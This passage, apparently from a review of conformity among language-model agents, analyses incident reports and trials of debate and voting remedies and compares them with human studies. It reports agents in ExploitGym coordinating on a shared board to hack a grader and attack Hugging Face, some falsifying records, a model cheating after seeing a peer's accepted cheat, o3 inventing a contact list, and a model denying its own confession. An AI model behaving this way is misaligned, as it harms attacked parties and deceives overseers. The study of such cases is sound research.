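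The agents also had a common incentive. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the hardest 22%. A task in that group was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other task. Wijk and colleagues had a language model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour with the most new participants. An agent could give several reasons.

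| Reason for joining | Agents |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target software | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The table supports the incentive explanation, since nearly all the agents hoped to learn about the grader. But the investigators had no time to check the classifications carefully, and models often leave peers' influence out of their reasoning, so social influence may have affected more than the 21 agents that mentioned helping peers. The attack never gave the agents a way to pass, so it only had to look useful for them to join. Many had no clear idea how it would help and hoped to find something worth sharing, so calculations about their own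 chances can't fully explain why they joined.

Training is another possible explanation. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company had trained the main model for persistence and collaboration between agents, so the model may have treated a peer's assignment as an instruction. GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, accounted for about 10% of the records investigators collected by searching for use of the board, but only about 5% of the agents in the attack. It may have been less willing to join, or its runs may have been shorter or taken place at other times.

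Later experiments in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreated the first step of this account. Agents began to coordinate when one line in their configuration listed a shared message board, without needing an established majority to follow.

*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) randomly assigned each team a peer that cheated, was honest or stayed silent. In 60 teams that mixed different models, cheating rates were 71.7% with a cheating peer, 65.0% with an honest one and 60.0% with a silent one. In the main experiment, the peer had no effect on the three models that cheated most and changed behaviour only in models that were still deciding when it posted. Many ExploitGym agents were already looking for ways to cheat when they found the board. Their peers may therefore have influenced which plan they joined more than whether they broke the rules.

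An agent can also take a peer's example as permission. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), an Anthropic model that seldom cheated on its own did so in nearly every case once a shared record showed that a teammate had cheated and the system had accepted it. The model could learn from the record both what a peer had done and what the system would allow. Similarly, in the ExploitGym incident, a report that an intrusion had worked was useful information no matter how many agents were taking part. The incident is good evidence that agents acted on one another's discoveries and requests, but weak evidence that they joined because most others had.

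### A contact list that never existed

In the AI Village, a project run by the research group AI Digest, models with their own computers and a shared chat pursue open-ended goals. Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, describes how o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, invented a list of 93 contacts while the agents were organising a public event. The other agents accepted that the list was real, and the error cost them over eight hours. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* gives the details:

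1. The o3 agent told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look up the list.
2. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one with the list's name.
3. All four agents searched for the missing contacts for four days, although several people told them that the list had never existed.
4. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox, and produced a list of the agents and the project's helpdesk.

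Tekofsky attributes the spread of the belief to sycophantic agreement, but this is an inference from seeing agents repeat the claim and act on it. The agents may instead have had no reason to suspect that a teammate had made it up, and an empty file with the right name could have looked like a list that someone had lost.

The belief probably persisted because of the agents' saved notes. AI Digest's day-by-day page, *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, shows an organiser telling the agents that one of them had probably invented some lost sign-ups and that all of them had then saved the claim to memory. This was apparently part of the same confusion. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* explains that Village agents repeatedly shorten their notes, which can preserve a conclusion but lose the doubts about it. Once an agent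 reads a false claim in its own notes, it can keep believing the claim without its peers repeating it. Batra and colleagues' models likewise gave a text more weight when the prompt labelled it as their own.

Kozobarich also describes a game in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 revealed in the group chat that it was a saboteur, then confidently denied having said so. Another agent produced the timestamped message, but the denial still led others to doubt the evidence, though they could have checked the record. The agent that had first noticed the confession apologised.

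But the agents didn't accept everything their peers offered. They ignored a picture that Gemini 2.5 Pro had emailed to all of them for the event. AI Digest has not worked out why only some information spreads.

Agents could also benefit from accepting a peer's claim. In a computer game competition, agents announced which games were going well, and those that copied these choices scored higher than they would have alone. When AI Digest repeated the competition without these announcements, each agent stayed with the first game it had tried.

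### What case reports add, and what they lack

Most experiments on group influence last a few rounds. The ExploitGym agents worked together for days and the Village agents for weeks, long enough for claims to enter their notes, for new leaders to replace old ones, and for the agents to form rules that no experimenter had written. The stakes were also higher. Agents gave up their own chances of passing a test, and a real company was attacked, whereas in the test for normative influence an agent only had to choose which fruit to display.

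Neither case has a proper control group. Wijk and colleagues' records cover agents that used the board, and agents looking for a way to cheat were more likely to find the board. The 90% participation rate therefore doesn't measure how often agents in general would join such an attack. A controlled rerun could give agents the same reports with and without the number of participants, but OpenAI has deactivated the main model and barred its researchers from using it.

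The records also contain only slightly more than 90% of the activity on the board, and agents had falsified small parts of at least 7% of the records. The investigators had six days on site, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, to read most of the material. They warn that the model made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading.

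AI Digest's two accounts of the contact list differ on whether it appeared before or after the agents stopped searching for a venue. One account was written by a language model and carries a warning about possible errors. Tekofsky calls the Village's events "existence proofs", meaning that they show what agents can do but not how often they do it. Observers are also less likely to write a case report about a group that quickly rejects an invented list.

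## Trials of remedies

A low conformity rate alone doesn't show that a remedy works, because a model that ignores the other agents' answers would also have a low rate. A useful remedy reduces changes from right answers to wrong ones without blocking changes from wrong to right.

Suppose three agents answer 100 questions, and a vote on their first answers gets 60 right. In an ordinary discussion, bad arguments overturn 3 of the 60 correct decisions and good arguments fix 8 of the 40 wrong ones. With an added instruction for every agent to stand by its own judgment, fewer correct decisions are overturned, but fewer wrong ones are fixed.

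| | Vote without discussion | Ordinary discussion | Agents told to hold firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions changed from right to wrong | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Decisions changed from wrong to right | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Correct decisions at the end | 60 | 65 | 61 |

The instruction prevents two-thirds of the harmful changes, but the group ends up with four fewer correct decisions because its members have stopped listening. If $a$ is the share of decisions that are right before discussion, a remedy raises accuracy only if

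$$a \times (\text{fall in harmful rate}) > (1-a) \times (\text{fall in useful rate})$$

Here the left side is 0.6 × 3.3, or 2 points, and the right side is 0.4 × 15, or 6 points.

Hao and colleagues' instruction to judge independently had a similar problem. Among the agents most likely to follow a peer, it prevented more corrections than harmful switches. Written reasoning, standardised probabilities and a prompt to stay open-minded also target individual agents. Other remedies change what the agents exchange or how the group decides.

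Discussion must also be worth its cost. Three agents that talk for three rounds write nine replies, and the later ones require longer prompts. The same money would pay for at least nine independent answers and a majority vote.

### Private first answers

In many discussions, one agent proposes a solution and the others respond to it. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) noticed that the later agents often just improved the first agent's answer. They tried several ways to prevent this, using groups of three Llama 3 agents and questions from StrategyQA that take several steps of reasoning.

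In the first method, every agent wrote its own solution before reading anyone else's, and the discussion then continued as usual. Kaesberg and colleagues report an average accuracy gain of 3.3 percentage points, although the averages in their table, 58.3% and 62.8%, differ by 4.5. The second method also began with private solutions, but afterwards agents saw only one another's solutions from the previous round. Accuracy rose by 7.4 points to 65.7%. Telling agents to be critical made little difference, and letting them share their reasoning but not their answers lowered accuracy by 6.4 points.

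Private drafts take almost no extra computation, because each agent has to write a first reply anyway. But the drafts are independent answers, so the group could vote on them immediately and skip the later rounds. Kaesberg and colleagues compared their methods with a single model's written reasoning, which scored 55.5%, but not with such a vote. Their results support writing first answers privately, but don't show that the later discussion justified the extra computation.

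### Mixed models

*Group Perspective Matters* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared debates among copies of one model with debates among different models. Three copies of Qwen3-8B scored 40.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B replaced two of the copies, the score rose to 57.3%. Giving the three copies different personas instead raised the score only to 40.7%, so personas were a poor substitute for different models.

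Larger models also scored higher in a mixed group. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, while a group of Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 scored 82%.

Some of these gains may come from adding a stronger model rather than from mixing models. The comparison doesn't include each model's score when working alone, or a vote on the mixed group's first answers. Such a vote should also benefit from mixing, since models from different families tend to share fewer errors than copies of the same model.

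### Removing names

In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested whether agents judge answers differently when they can't tell who wrote them. Five copies of a model answered a question, and each then read its own reply and one peer's. The ordinary prompt labeled the agent's own reply "your most recent opinion" and the peer's reply as another agent's. The anonymous prompt listed both as agents' opinions, in random order.

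When Qwen2.5-32B disagreed with its peer on medical exam questions, it adopted the peer's answer 80.0% of the time and kept its own 19.2% of the time. Without names, it adopted the peer's answer 51.2% of the time and kept its own 48.8% of the time. Across 20 combinations of five models and four test sets, names shifted agents towards their peers' answers in 18 and towards their own in the other two, both with Mistral-7B.

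The even split is partly a result of the design, because an agent that can't identify its own reply can't favour it. The direction of the bias is more surprising, since Batra and colleagues found that labelling a text as an agent's own gave it more influence. The prompts may explain the difference. In the ordinary version, the peer's reply comes last, and the agent is then told to consider "these agents' opinions" and update its response, which could sound like a request to move towards the peer. In the anonymous version, the same request covers both replies. The experiment changes the labels, the order and the meaning of the instruction all at once.

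Removing names reduced harmful changes more than useful ones. For Qwen2.5-32B on the medical questions, the rate of changes from right to wrong answers fell by 64.3%, while the rate of changes from wrong to right fell by 14.9%. Yet the accuracy of the groups in the study stayed about the same.

Choi and colleagues offer a proof that this is to be expected. If every copy of a model answers correctly 60% of the time, an agent that counts a peer's answer as evidence still has an expected accuracy of 60%, because the peer is no more accurate than the agent. The proof treats answers as votes and leaves out the arguments behind them. Voting can also hide improvements in individual answers, because a group's decision often stays the same when one member changes its answer.

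Anonymity requires no extra replies, but it could hide useful information about expertise. Choi and colleagues found that it reduced agreement with a "doctor" and with a general "assistant" by a third in each case. The doctor was no more accurate than the assistant, so hiding their roles withheld no useful information. Anonymity may make a debate fairer, but these results give no reason to choose debate over a vote on the first answers, which takes less computation.

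### Showing confidence

Another approach tells agents how confident their peers are. In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (Lin and Hooi, 2025), GPT-4o-mini debated with either Llama-3.1-70B or Phi-4, a small Microsoft model. Each message carried a confidence score from 0 to 100, based on either the probability the model gave to its answer or the model's own estimate.

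Models are often overconfident, and a score of 80 from one may not mean the same as 80 from another. Lin and Hooi therefore calibrated the scores, which means adjusting them so that answers with a score of 80 are right about 80% of the time. Their most reliable method, Platt scaling, turns a raw score $s$ into a probability:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(As+B)}}$$

The numbers $A$ and $B$ come from a separate set of questions with known answers.

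On MMLU, GPT-4o-mini and Llama together scored 78.3% when they debated without confidence scores and 83.3% when they debated with calibrated answer probabilities. Llama alone scored 82.0%, so the pair did worse in ordinary debate than its better member did alone. Llama's own final answers were right 76.7% of the time after ordinary debate and 83.4% of the time with access to its peer's confidence scores.

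Part of the pair's gain came from a change in how it broke ties. When the two agents still disagreed, the ordinary version picked an answer at random, while the new version picked the more confident agent's answer. Llama's improvement shows that the confidence scores also affected the discussion, but a fair test would use them to break ties in both versions.

Confidence scores did not help when they were badly calibrated. With GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 on MMLU, raw answer probabilities gave 80.1% accuracy, compared with 80.5% without scores and 83.5% after Platt scaling. The raw scores became more misleading as the debate went on. When one agent was right, the other was wrong and their scores differed, the correct agent was the more confident one 60.8% of the time at first but only 27.3% after one round. Histogram binning, another calibration method, lowered the same pair's accuracy on a set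 of hard arithmetic problems from 69.3% without scores to 67.5% when applied to the models' own estimates. Phi-4 alone scored 76.0% on those problems.

Lin and Hooi also tested a debate in which one agent had to oppose the other. It did worse than ordinary debate in seven of eight comparisons, and the opposing agent gave wrong answers even to questions it could have answered correctly.

Sharing confidence requires collecting questions with known answers, and one version also needs probabilities that some companies don't reveal. A two-agent debate with three rounds takes six replies, but the main results don't include a vote among six independent answers. The gain over such a vote may be smaller than the gain over ordinary debate.

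### Choosing who reads whom

Wu and colleagues' system, DEAR, controls which peers each agent reads. It has three agents and up to three rounds:

1. After each round, a program measures how similar the agents' conclusions and reasoning are.
2. A small trained network decides which peers' messages each agent will see.
3. A second network sets how much randomness each agent uses when it writes its next reply.

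Both networks learn from practice debates, with a reward when the group's final answer is correct. The language models themselves don't change.

Wu and colleagues measure two rates in rounds where one answer has more supporters than any other:

$$\text{harmful conformity} = \frac{\text{right minority answers that change to the wrong majority answer}}{\text{right minority answers facing a wrong majority}}$$

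$$\text{beneficial conformity} = \frac{\text{wrong minority answers that change to the right majority answer}}{\text{wrong minority answers facing a right majority}}$$

The paper calls the second rate "beneficial correction". With Qwen3-8B, DEAR improved both rates on all four test sets.

| Test set | Harmful: ordinary debate | Harmful: DEAR | Beneficial: ordinary debate | Beneficial: DEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
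| GSM8K (school maths) | 43.3% | 12.5% | 65.2% | 84.2% |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 51.4% | 18.3% | 73.9% | 82.5% |
| ARC-C (school science) | 22.5% | 14.2% | 74.5% | 94.5% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 41.7% | 18.3% | 79.3% | 86.7% |

The large improvement on GSM8K raised accuracy only from 93.5% to 94.0%, or by two questions in 400. A vote on the first answers was wrong on only about 28 questions, so the harmful rate is based on a few dozen cases at most. The rates also describe agents in a minority, whose changes can't decide a vote by themselves, so holding out helps only if such an agent later persuades another one.

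Wu and colleagues describe a physics question that two agents at first got wrong and one got right. DEAR hid the others' messages from the correct agent, which checked its reasoning and kept its answer. One of the two wrong agents then corrected itself after reading its peers' arguments, and the other did so a round later.

CortexDebate, an earlier method, uses the models' confidence to decide which models read which others. On MATH-500 it lowered harmful conformity from 51.4% to 23.3%, but it also lowered beneficial conformity from 73.9% to 59.6%, and accuracy fell from 76.3% to 69.3%.

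Wu and colleagues also report independent votes, which allows a direct comparison. The next table gives accuracy with Qwen3-8B and then the average number of tokens per question, in thousands.

| Test set | Vote of 3 | Vote of 16 | Ordinary debate | DEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93.0% (1.1) | 93.5% (5.4) | 93.5% (11.1) | 94.0% (7.6) |
| MATH-500 | 74.0% (3.4) | 75.8% (16.9) | 76.3% (30.8) | 85.0% (8.4) |
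| ARC-C | 91.0% (1.5) | 95.0% (8.1) | 90.0% (15.7) | 93.3% (4.6) |
| TruthfulQA | 74.0% (1.9) | 70.5% (7.5) | 68.8% (20.2) | 80.8% (4.8) |

On MATH-500, ordinary debate scored only 2.3 points higher than a vote of three while using about nine times as many tokens, and it did worse than that vote on ARC-C and TruthfulQA. DEAR beat the vote of 16 on three of the four test sets and used fewer tokens on two of those three.

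The closest comparison at equal token use comes from tests with GPT-4o-mini. Over four sets of maths problems, DEAR and the vote of 16 each used 11,100 tokens per question, and DEAR scored 65.1% while the vote scored 59.7%. On GSM8K alone, however, the vote scored higher, with 96.3% to DEAR's 95.0%.

The token counts exclude DEAR's training, which took three to five hours on one graphics card and required questions with known answers. The vote had no such training, and part of DEAR's advantage may come from adjusting randomness rather than from controlling who reads whom. Performance also fell when the task changed. With GPT-4o-mini on TruthfulQA, DEAR scored 83.5% after training on science questions but 76.0% after training on maths, which is still above the 70.5% from a vote of 16. For newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Wu and colleagues compare DEAR only with other forms of debate.

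### Slowing the loss of diversity

Many discussions concern questions with no correct answer, where a remedy can at most preserve a range of views. Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, had 25 agents discuss abortion, climate policy, immigration or elections for ten rounds. The agents had different jobs and opening opinions, but all the agents in a group ran on the same model, which had 7 or 8 billion parameters. Another model rated the opinion in each reply on a scale from −1 to +1, and the researchers measured diversity as the variance of these ratings.

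They also ran every set of agents alone, with each agent rereading only its own replies. Variance still fell by 44% in these solo runs, compared with 70% to 86% in groups, depending on which replies each agent could read. In 53 of 108 group runs, all the agents that still took a side ended on the same side.

Fadel and colleagues tried three ways to slow this:

- With Private Anchor, each agent writes a private reply as well as a public one, and the prompt tells it how strongly to lean on its own view.
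- Order-Balanced Memory-Reinforced Debate removes names, merges repeated arguments and brings back arguments from a side that has nearly vanished. Each agent answers twice, with the two sides in opposite orders, and its opinion changes only if both answers move in the same direction.
- With Role-Grounding Reasoning, each agent begins with an observation from its own job and has to use it in its argument.

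| Method | Final variance | Average round by which variance had halved | Replies per agent per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 0.113 | 2.8 | 1 |
| Private Anchor, public replies | 0.179 | 3.9 | 4 or 5 |
| Order-Balanced Debate | 0.226 | 4.0 | at least 2 |
| Role-Grounding Reasoning | 0.187 | 3.6 | 1 |

None of the methods preserved as much diversity as keeping the agents apart, which left a final variance of 0.324. Each method delayed the halving of variance by about one round, but variance still halved in most runs. In the ten groups that had stayed as diverse as their members were alone, the methods usually lowered variance, although unusually diverse groups would probably be less diverse on a second run anyway.

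Order-Balanced Debate also preserves variance partly by construction, because it rejects any change that depends on the order of the arguments. The rule is sensible if order is irrelevant, but it could also block changes justified by a good argument. Without correct answers, the experiment can't show whether it did. The simple alternative is again to collect opinions before the agents talk. Fadel and colleagues recommend this because, by the second round, groups had already lost 62% to 69% of the variance they would eventually lose.

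### Voting or reaching agreement

The rule a group uses to reach a decision can matter as much as its discussion. Kaesberg and colleagues compared four kinds of vote with three kinds of consensus, using three Llama 3 8B agents with different expert roles. For a vote, the agents discussed the question for three rounds and then chose among the proposed solutions. For consensus, they revised one shared solution until more than half, more than two-thirds or all of them agreed.

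| Test set | Voting | Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 51.7% | 54.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 31.1% | 36.0% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 29.7% | 31.0% |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| StrategyQA (reasoning in steps) | 58.6% | 58.4% |
| MuSR (long mysteries) | 54.8% | 28.4% |

SQuAD's figures are scores out of 100 for overlap with the correct answer. The voting averages leave out approval voting, in which agents may support any number of solutions. Agents often supported all of them, and 59% of the groups using approval voting never reached a decision.

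Kaesberg and colleagues conclude that consensus works better for knowledge questions, where it led voting by 2.8 points on average, and that voting works better for reasoning, where it led by 13.2 points. The conclusion about reasoning depends on the choice of tests, because voting led by 26.4 points on MuSR but only 0.2 on StrategyQA. Within SQuAD, consensus did better on questions that the text didn't answer.

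Consensus also took fewer rounds of discussion than voting, 1.42 on average compared with 3.38, so the extra rounds could explain part of the difference in their results. These agents agreed much faster than Ersoz's jurors, probably because nobody had assigned them opposing positions. In a separate test on StrategyQA, accuracy tended to fall as agents talked for more rounds before voting and to rise as more agents took part. That favours using a fixed budget for more answers rather than longer discussions.

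A third option is to have one more model read the independent answers and decide. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, compared this with debate for panels that choose the better of two chatbot responses. They changed something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the responses, and counted how often the verdict stayed the same. A judge running on a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen kept the same verdict 77.2% of the time before debate. After one round of debate, this fell to 69.6% with a critic running on the same model and to 59.4% with DeepSeek-V3 as the critic.

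Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias. But some of the drop may be ordinary variation, because the prompt encouraged the critic to disagree, and a debate repeated with the same order could also end differently. The extra model was less affected by the biases, especially when it wrote its own verdict instead of choosing one of the panel's. This arrangement requires one more reply than a vote and keeps the judges' first opinions independent.

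## How far the resemblance to people goes

Papers on conformity in language models usually compare their results with a single human figure, such as Asch's conformity rate of 36.8%, and papers on anchoring and framing often do the same with Tversky and Kahneman's results. Each figure comes from one experiment under particular conditions. Later studies of people found conformity rates well above and below Asch's, so whether a model looks more conformist than people depends partly on which human study the researcher picks.

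### The size of the human effects

*Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) combined 133 experiments that used Asch's line-judging task, with 4,627 participants in 17 countries. When the majority was wrong, participants erred on an average of 29% of trials, but the average in individual experiments ranged from 0% to 60%. In experiments that used Asch's 1956 lines and had actors in the room, the average was 25%, well below Asch's own result.

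Conformity was higher in countries whose culture puts the group before the individual. In the United States, it declined from the 1950s onwards. American participants also conformed less when the majority belonged to another group or chose a line further from the right length. Together, the conditions Bond and Smith recorded explained less than a fifth of the variation between the American results.

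In 14 of the 133 experiments, the majority never learned the participant's answer. Bond and Smith expected this to lower conformity by weakening normative influence, but they found no significant difference.

Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment at the University of Bern, with five actors in each group and 202 participants in the final analysis. People erred on 33% of the trials where the actors were wrong, with rates ranging from 10% to 47% between trials. Other participants, who earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer, erred 25% of the time.

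Earlier experiments with payment had conflicting results. Franzen and Mader describe one by Baron and colleagues in which payment halved conformity on an easy eyewitness task but raised it on a hard one. This makes sense if people treat the others' answers as evidence, because someone who badly wants to be right but can't tell the answer has good reason to follow the group.

In the second part of the Bern experiment, the actors all gave the same answer, yes or no, to each of five political questions. When they said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of participants agreed, compared with 29% when they said the opposite. The difference averaged 38 percentage points over the five questions. Franzen and Mader treat this as close to their 33% error rate for lines, but the 38 points combine a push towards yes in one group with a push towards no in the other, and no participants answered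 alone to provide a baseline. If the two pushes were equally strong, each would be 19 points.

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combined 2,601 results and found that estimates made after high and low anchors differed by an average of 0.825 standard deviations. If estimates follow a bell curve, someone who saw the high anchor would give a larger estimate than someone who saw the low one about 72% of the time. The effect was smaller, or absent, when people just came across a number before making a judgment. The slot-machine sentences that Owusu and colleagues put before their questions look like this weaker kind of anchor, so the wheel-of-fortune experiment may be the wrong human baseline for their models.

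In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, many laboratories tested 13 psychological effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples. Ten replicated consistently, including anchoring and gain–loss framing, according to Scientific American's *Dozens of Labs Respond to Call to Bolster Reliability of Psychology Research*. Results differed little between people who took part online and in a laboratory, or between those in the United States and elsewhere.

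Anchoring is a reliable effect in people, but its size varies. Simonsohn (2015), in *“The” Effect Size Does Not Exist*, points out that it depends on the topic, the person's expertise and how informative the anchor seems, so an average over studies depends on which studies researchers chose to run. Röseler, Weber and colleagues, in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, analysed more than 50,000 estimates and found that existing tests can't reliably measure how prone an individual is to anchoring. A single "anchoring score" for a model therefore has no well-measured human equivalent.

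### People and models judging the same debates

Few studies give people and models the same task. Models followed early choices more than people did in the song-recommendation experiment, though the task differed between people and models. They also recovered less of their peers' information than people did in the hidden-profile experiment. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, with 507 people and more than 75,000 model judgments.

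Each judge chose which of two statements about an unfamiliar technology was true. One pair concerned American policy in the 1970s. The true statement described a ban on supersonic passenger flights, and the false one described research that the government abandoned as unviable. After choosing, the judge read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the statements over three turns, and then chose again. The table shows how often judges were right.

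| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People judging alone | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People who later discussed it in a group | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only three of these changes were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests: the gain for people judging alone, the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma.

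The human gain of 16 points may be an overestimate. It comes from about 90 people who began below the 50% expected from guessing, and a group with an unlucky start tends to do better the second time. The people in the second row started near 50% and gained 11 points, which suggests debate did help.

The paper's title overstates the contrast with models. Most of the models already had most of the answers right before the debate, so they had less room to improve, and all but Gemma ended up more accurate than the people. Carro and colleagues also ran a version in which the prompt gave half the judges a true general belief about the topic and the other half a false one. This lowered the models' starting accuracy to about 50%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 10 points and GPT-4o's by 7, both significant gains, while the other three large models hardly changed.

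However, assigned beliefs are a poor substitute for real ones. The prompt told a model to answer from the assigned viewpoint but to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a model may change its answer because of how it balances these instructions, rather than because its beliefs have changed.

### Judges in the minority

In some of the experiments, the judges discussed the question after the debate, in groups of two to four people, for 3 to 10 minutes. Their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%. Some may still have yielded, since changes in opposite directions can cancel out.

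Model judges in the minority changed their answers much more often than those in the majority. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with assigned beliefs, 25.1% of minority judges changed their answer, compared with 8.2% of majority judges. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%.

In the three-judge panels without a consensus rule, minority judges were more likely to give up a correct answer (25.8%) than to correct a wrong one (17.7%). The pattern reversed in panels that mixed models from several companies. In mixed panels of seven, 11.1% of correct minority judges gave up their answer and 27.8% of mistaken ones corrected theirs.

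Human groups aren't made up of copies of one person, so the panels that mixed different models are the fairer comparison with people. But the judges in those panels also had different personas, and Carro and colleagues can't tell whether the models or the personas caused the difference. For people, the most accurate method was a vote without discussion, weighted by each person's confidence, which was right 65.3% of the time.

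### One person among seven models

*Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models using a questionnaire and games of Werewolf. The questionnaire has 70 items about situations such as negotiating or speaking in public. Respondents who usually pick the more persuasive option score near 100, while those who usually pick the more compliant option score near 0. Twelve models, including GPT-3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, helped write the questionnaire, and their average scores ranged from 86.0 to 94.6.

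In games with randomly assigned roles, the models with lower scores won 54% to 57% of the time, and those with higher scores won 40% to 51%. He et al. conclude that compliance helps cooperation. But even the "compliant" models scored above 85, and the models also differ in age and general ability. GPT-3.5, one of the more persuasive models, is years older than some of the others, so weaker play could explain part of the gap in win rates.

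The human part of the study is small. Twenty people filled in an adapted questionnaire, and their scores were generally lower and more varied than the models'. To qualify for the games, people had to finish within a set time and score at least 35, a rule that could exclude the most compliant people. Twelve qualified. In each of 20 games, one person played with seven models.

| The person's side | Wins for that side with a person | Wins for that side in the matching games without people |
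|---|---|---|
| Villagers' side | 7 of 10 | 18 of 20 |
| Werewolves | 8 of 10 | 9 of 20 |

He and colleagues say the results point in the same direction as those from games played only by models. Ten games per condition are too few to show whether replacing a model with a person changes the outcome. In every game, seven of the eight players were still models, so even a close match would mostly show that models play similarly when one person joins them. The study is therefore weak evidence that people and models respond to group pressure in the same way.

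### When the model knows the experiment

Language models' training text includes descriptions of Asch's line experiment and the disease problem, usually with the results. A model that behaves like Asch's students may therefore be reproducing that text, a problem researchers call contamination.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested for it by varying the prompt and the task. The prompt either named the experiment, for example as a replication of Asch's conformity study, or presented the same task as routine. The task was either the textbook version or a new one with the same structure, such as matching strings of symbols instead of lines. The table gives the results for gpt-oss-120B.

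| Task | Experiment not named | Experiment named |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity, Asch's lines | 0% | 83.3% |
| Conformity, strings of symbols | 0% | 39.2% |
| Framing, disease problem | 0.020 | 0.619 |
| Framing, invented problem | 0.019 | 0.787 |

The framing figures are the differences between results under gain and loss wording, so 0.619 means 61.9 percentage points. Tversky and Kahneman's students had a gap of 50 points. This model showed almost no framing effect until the prompt named the experiment, and then it showed a larger one than the students had.

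Naming the experiment may have worked as an instruction. A cooperative model can infer from the phrase "conformity experiment" what a participant is expected to do, even if its training data included nothing about Asch. In some of the answers that agreed with the group, gpt-oss-120B stated the correct line and then wrote that it would go with the consensus.

The framing effect was larger for the invented problem, so simple recall of the textbook result can't explain it. Bose suggests the model may instead have learned a general script for how people behave in framing experiments. Recall is more plausible for Llama 3.3 70B. When the prompt named Asch's study and also described the model as warm and cooperative, Llama conformed 46.2% of the time with lines, the task Asch used, but only 3.8% with symbols.

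These findings have narrow support. Only the conformity test covered more than one model. In that test, the two Llama models conformed less than 1% of the time when they had no assigned personality, whether or not the prompt named the experiment. The framing test used one model and one scenario of each kind. When the prompt did not name the experiment, the model chose the certain option almost every time under both wordings, so its preference may have been too strong for the wording to shift. Bose has not tested whether a wrong label would work as well, or whether a model can recognise an experiment that the prompt does not name.

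Contamination also can't explain all the earlier evidence. The small models that Qu and colleagues tested conformed on multiple-choice questions that look nothing like Asch's lines, and Zhang and colleagues found framing effects in everyday requests for advice. A model could still recognise the general pattern of a unanimous group giving a wrong answer, but it could not be repeating a known result for those questions.

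The resemblance also varies between effects. For anchoring, naming the experiment made little difference. On general-knowledge questions, gpt-oss-120B typically ignored the anchor completely. On questions about invented quantities, it answered close to the anchor, which is reasonable when the prompt contains no other information. People usually fall between these extremes, and Bose uses an anchoring index of about 49% as the human baseline. The model showed no sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue a failing project because of what one has already spent on it. In people, that effect is about 35 points.

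### A share of people and a share of runs

Asch's 36.8% conformity rate is an average over people who differed widely in how often they yielded. The same rate for a model usually comes from one system answering many questions, or one question many times. A model could reach it by always yielding on about a third of the questions and never on the rest.

Bose found that this difference invalidated one experiment. People tend to overestimate how many others share their preferences, and the experiment tested whether a model does too. It asked the model to state a preference and guess how many others shared it, then compared the guess with the model's own answers in other runs. The model guessed a modest majority, but its answers were almost all the same. It seemed to underestimate agreement because the experiment treated repeated runs as a population of different people.

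If one copy of a model yields to a group, other copies will probably yield in the same situation. People vary more. A quarter of the students in Asch's conformity experiments never gave way, and a human group may include someone like them. A group of copies of one model can therefore be more fragile than a human group with the same average conformity rate.

### Whether the human terms fit

Some researchers apply terms for human behaviour to models because the behaviour looks similar. He and colleagues hold that models can show tendencies comparable to human ones, and propose using groups of models to study how people influence one another. Definitions in psychology give this view some support. *Conformity*, by Adetula, Adetula and colleagues, defines conformity as changing one's behaviour, judgment or opinion to match a group, without mentioning a motive. By that definition, a model conforms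 when it switches to its peers' answer because they gave it.

Bose argues that a model can produce the pattern of a human bias without having the bias. On this view, the likeness is superficial because a model has no standing in the group to lose, its peers are only text in a prompt, and it may be imitating an experiment described in its training data.

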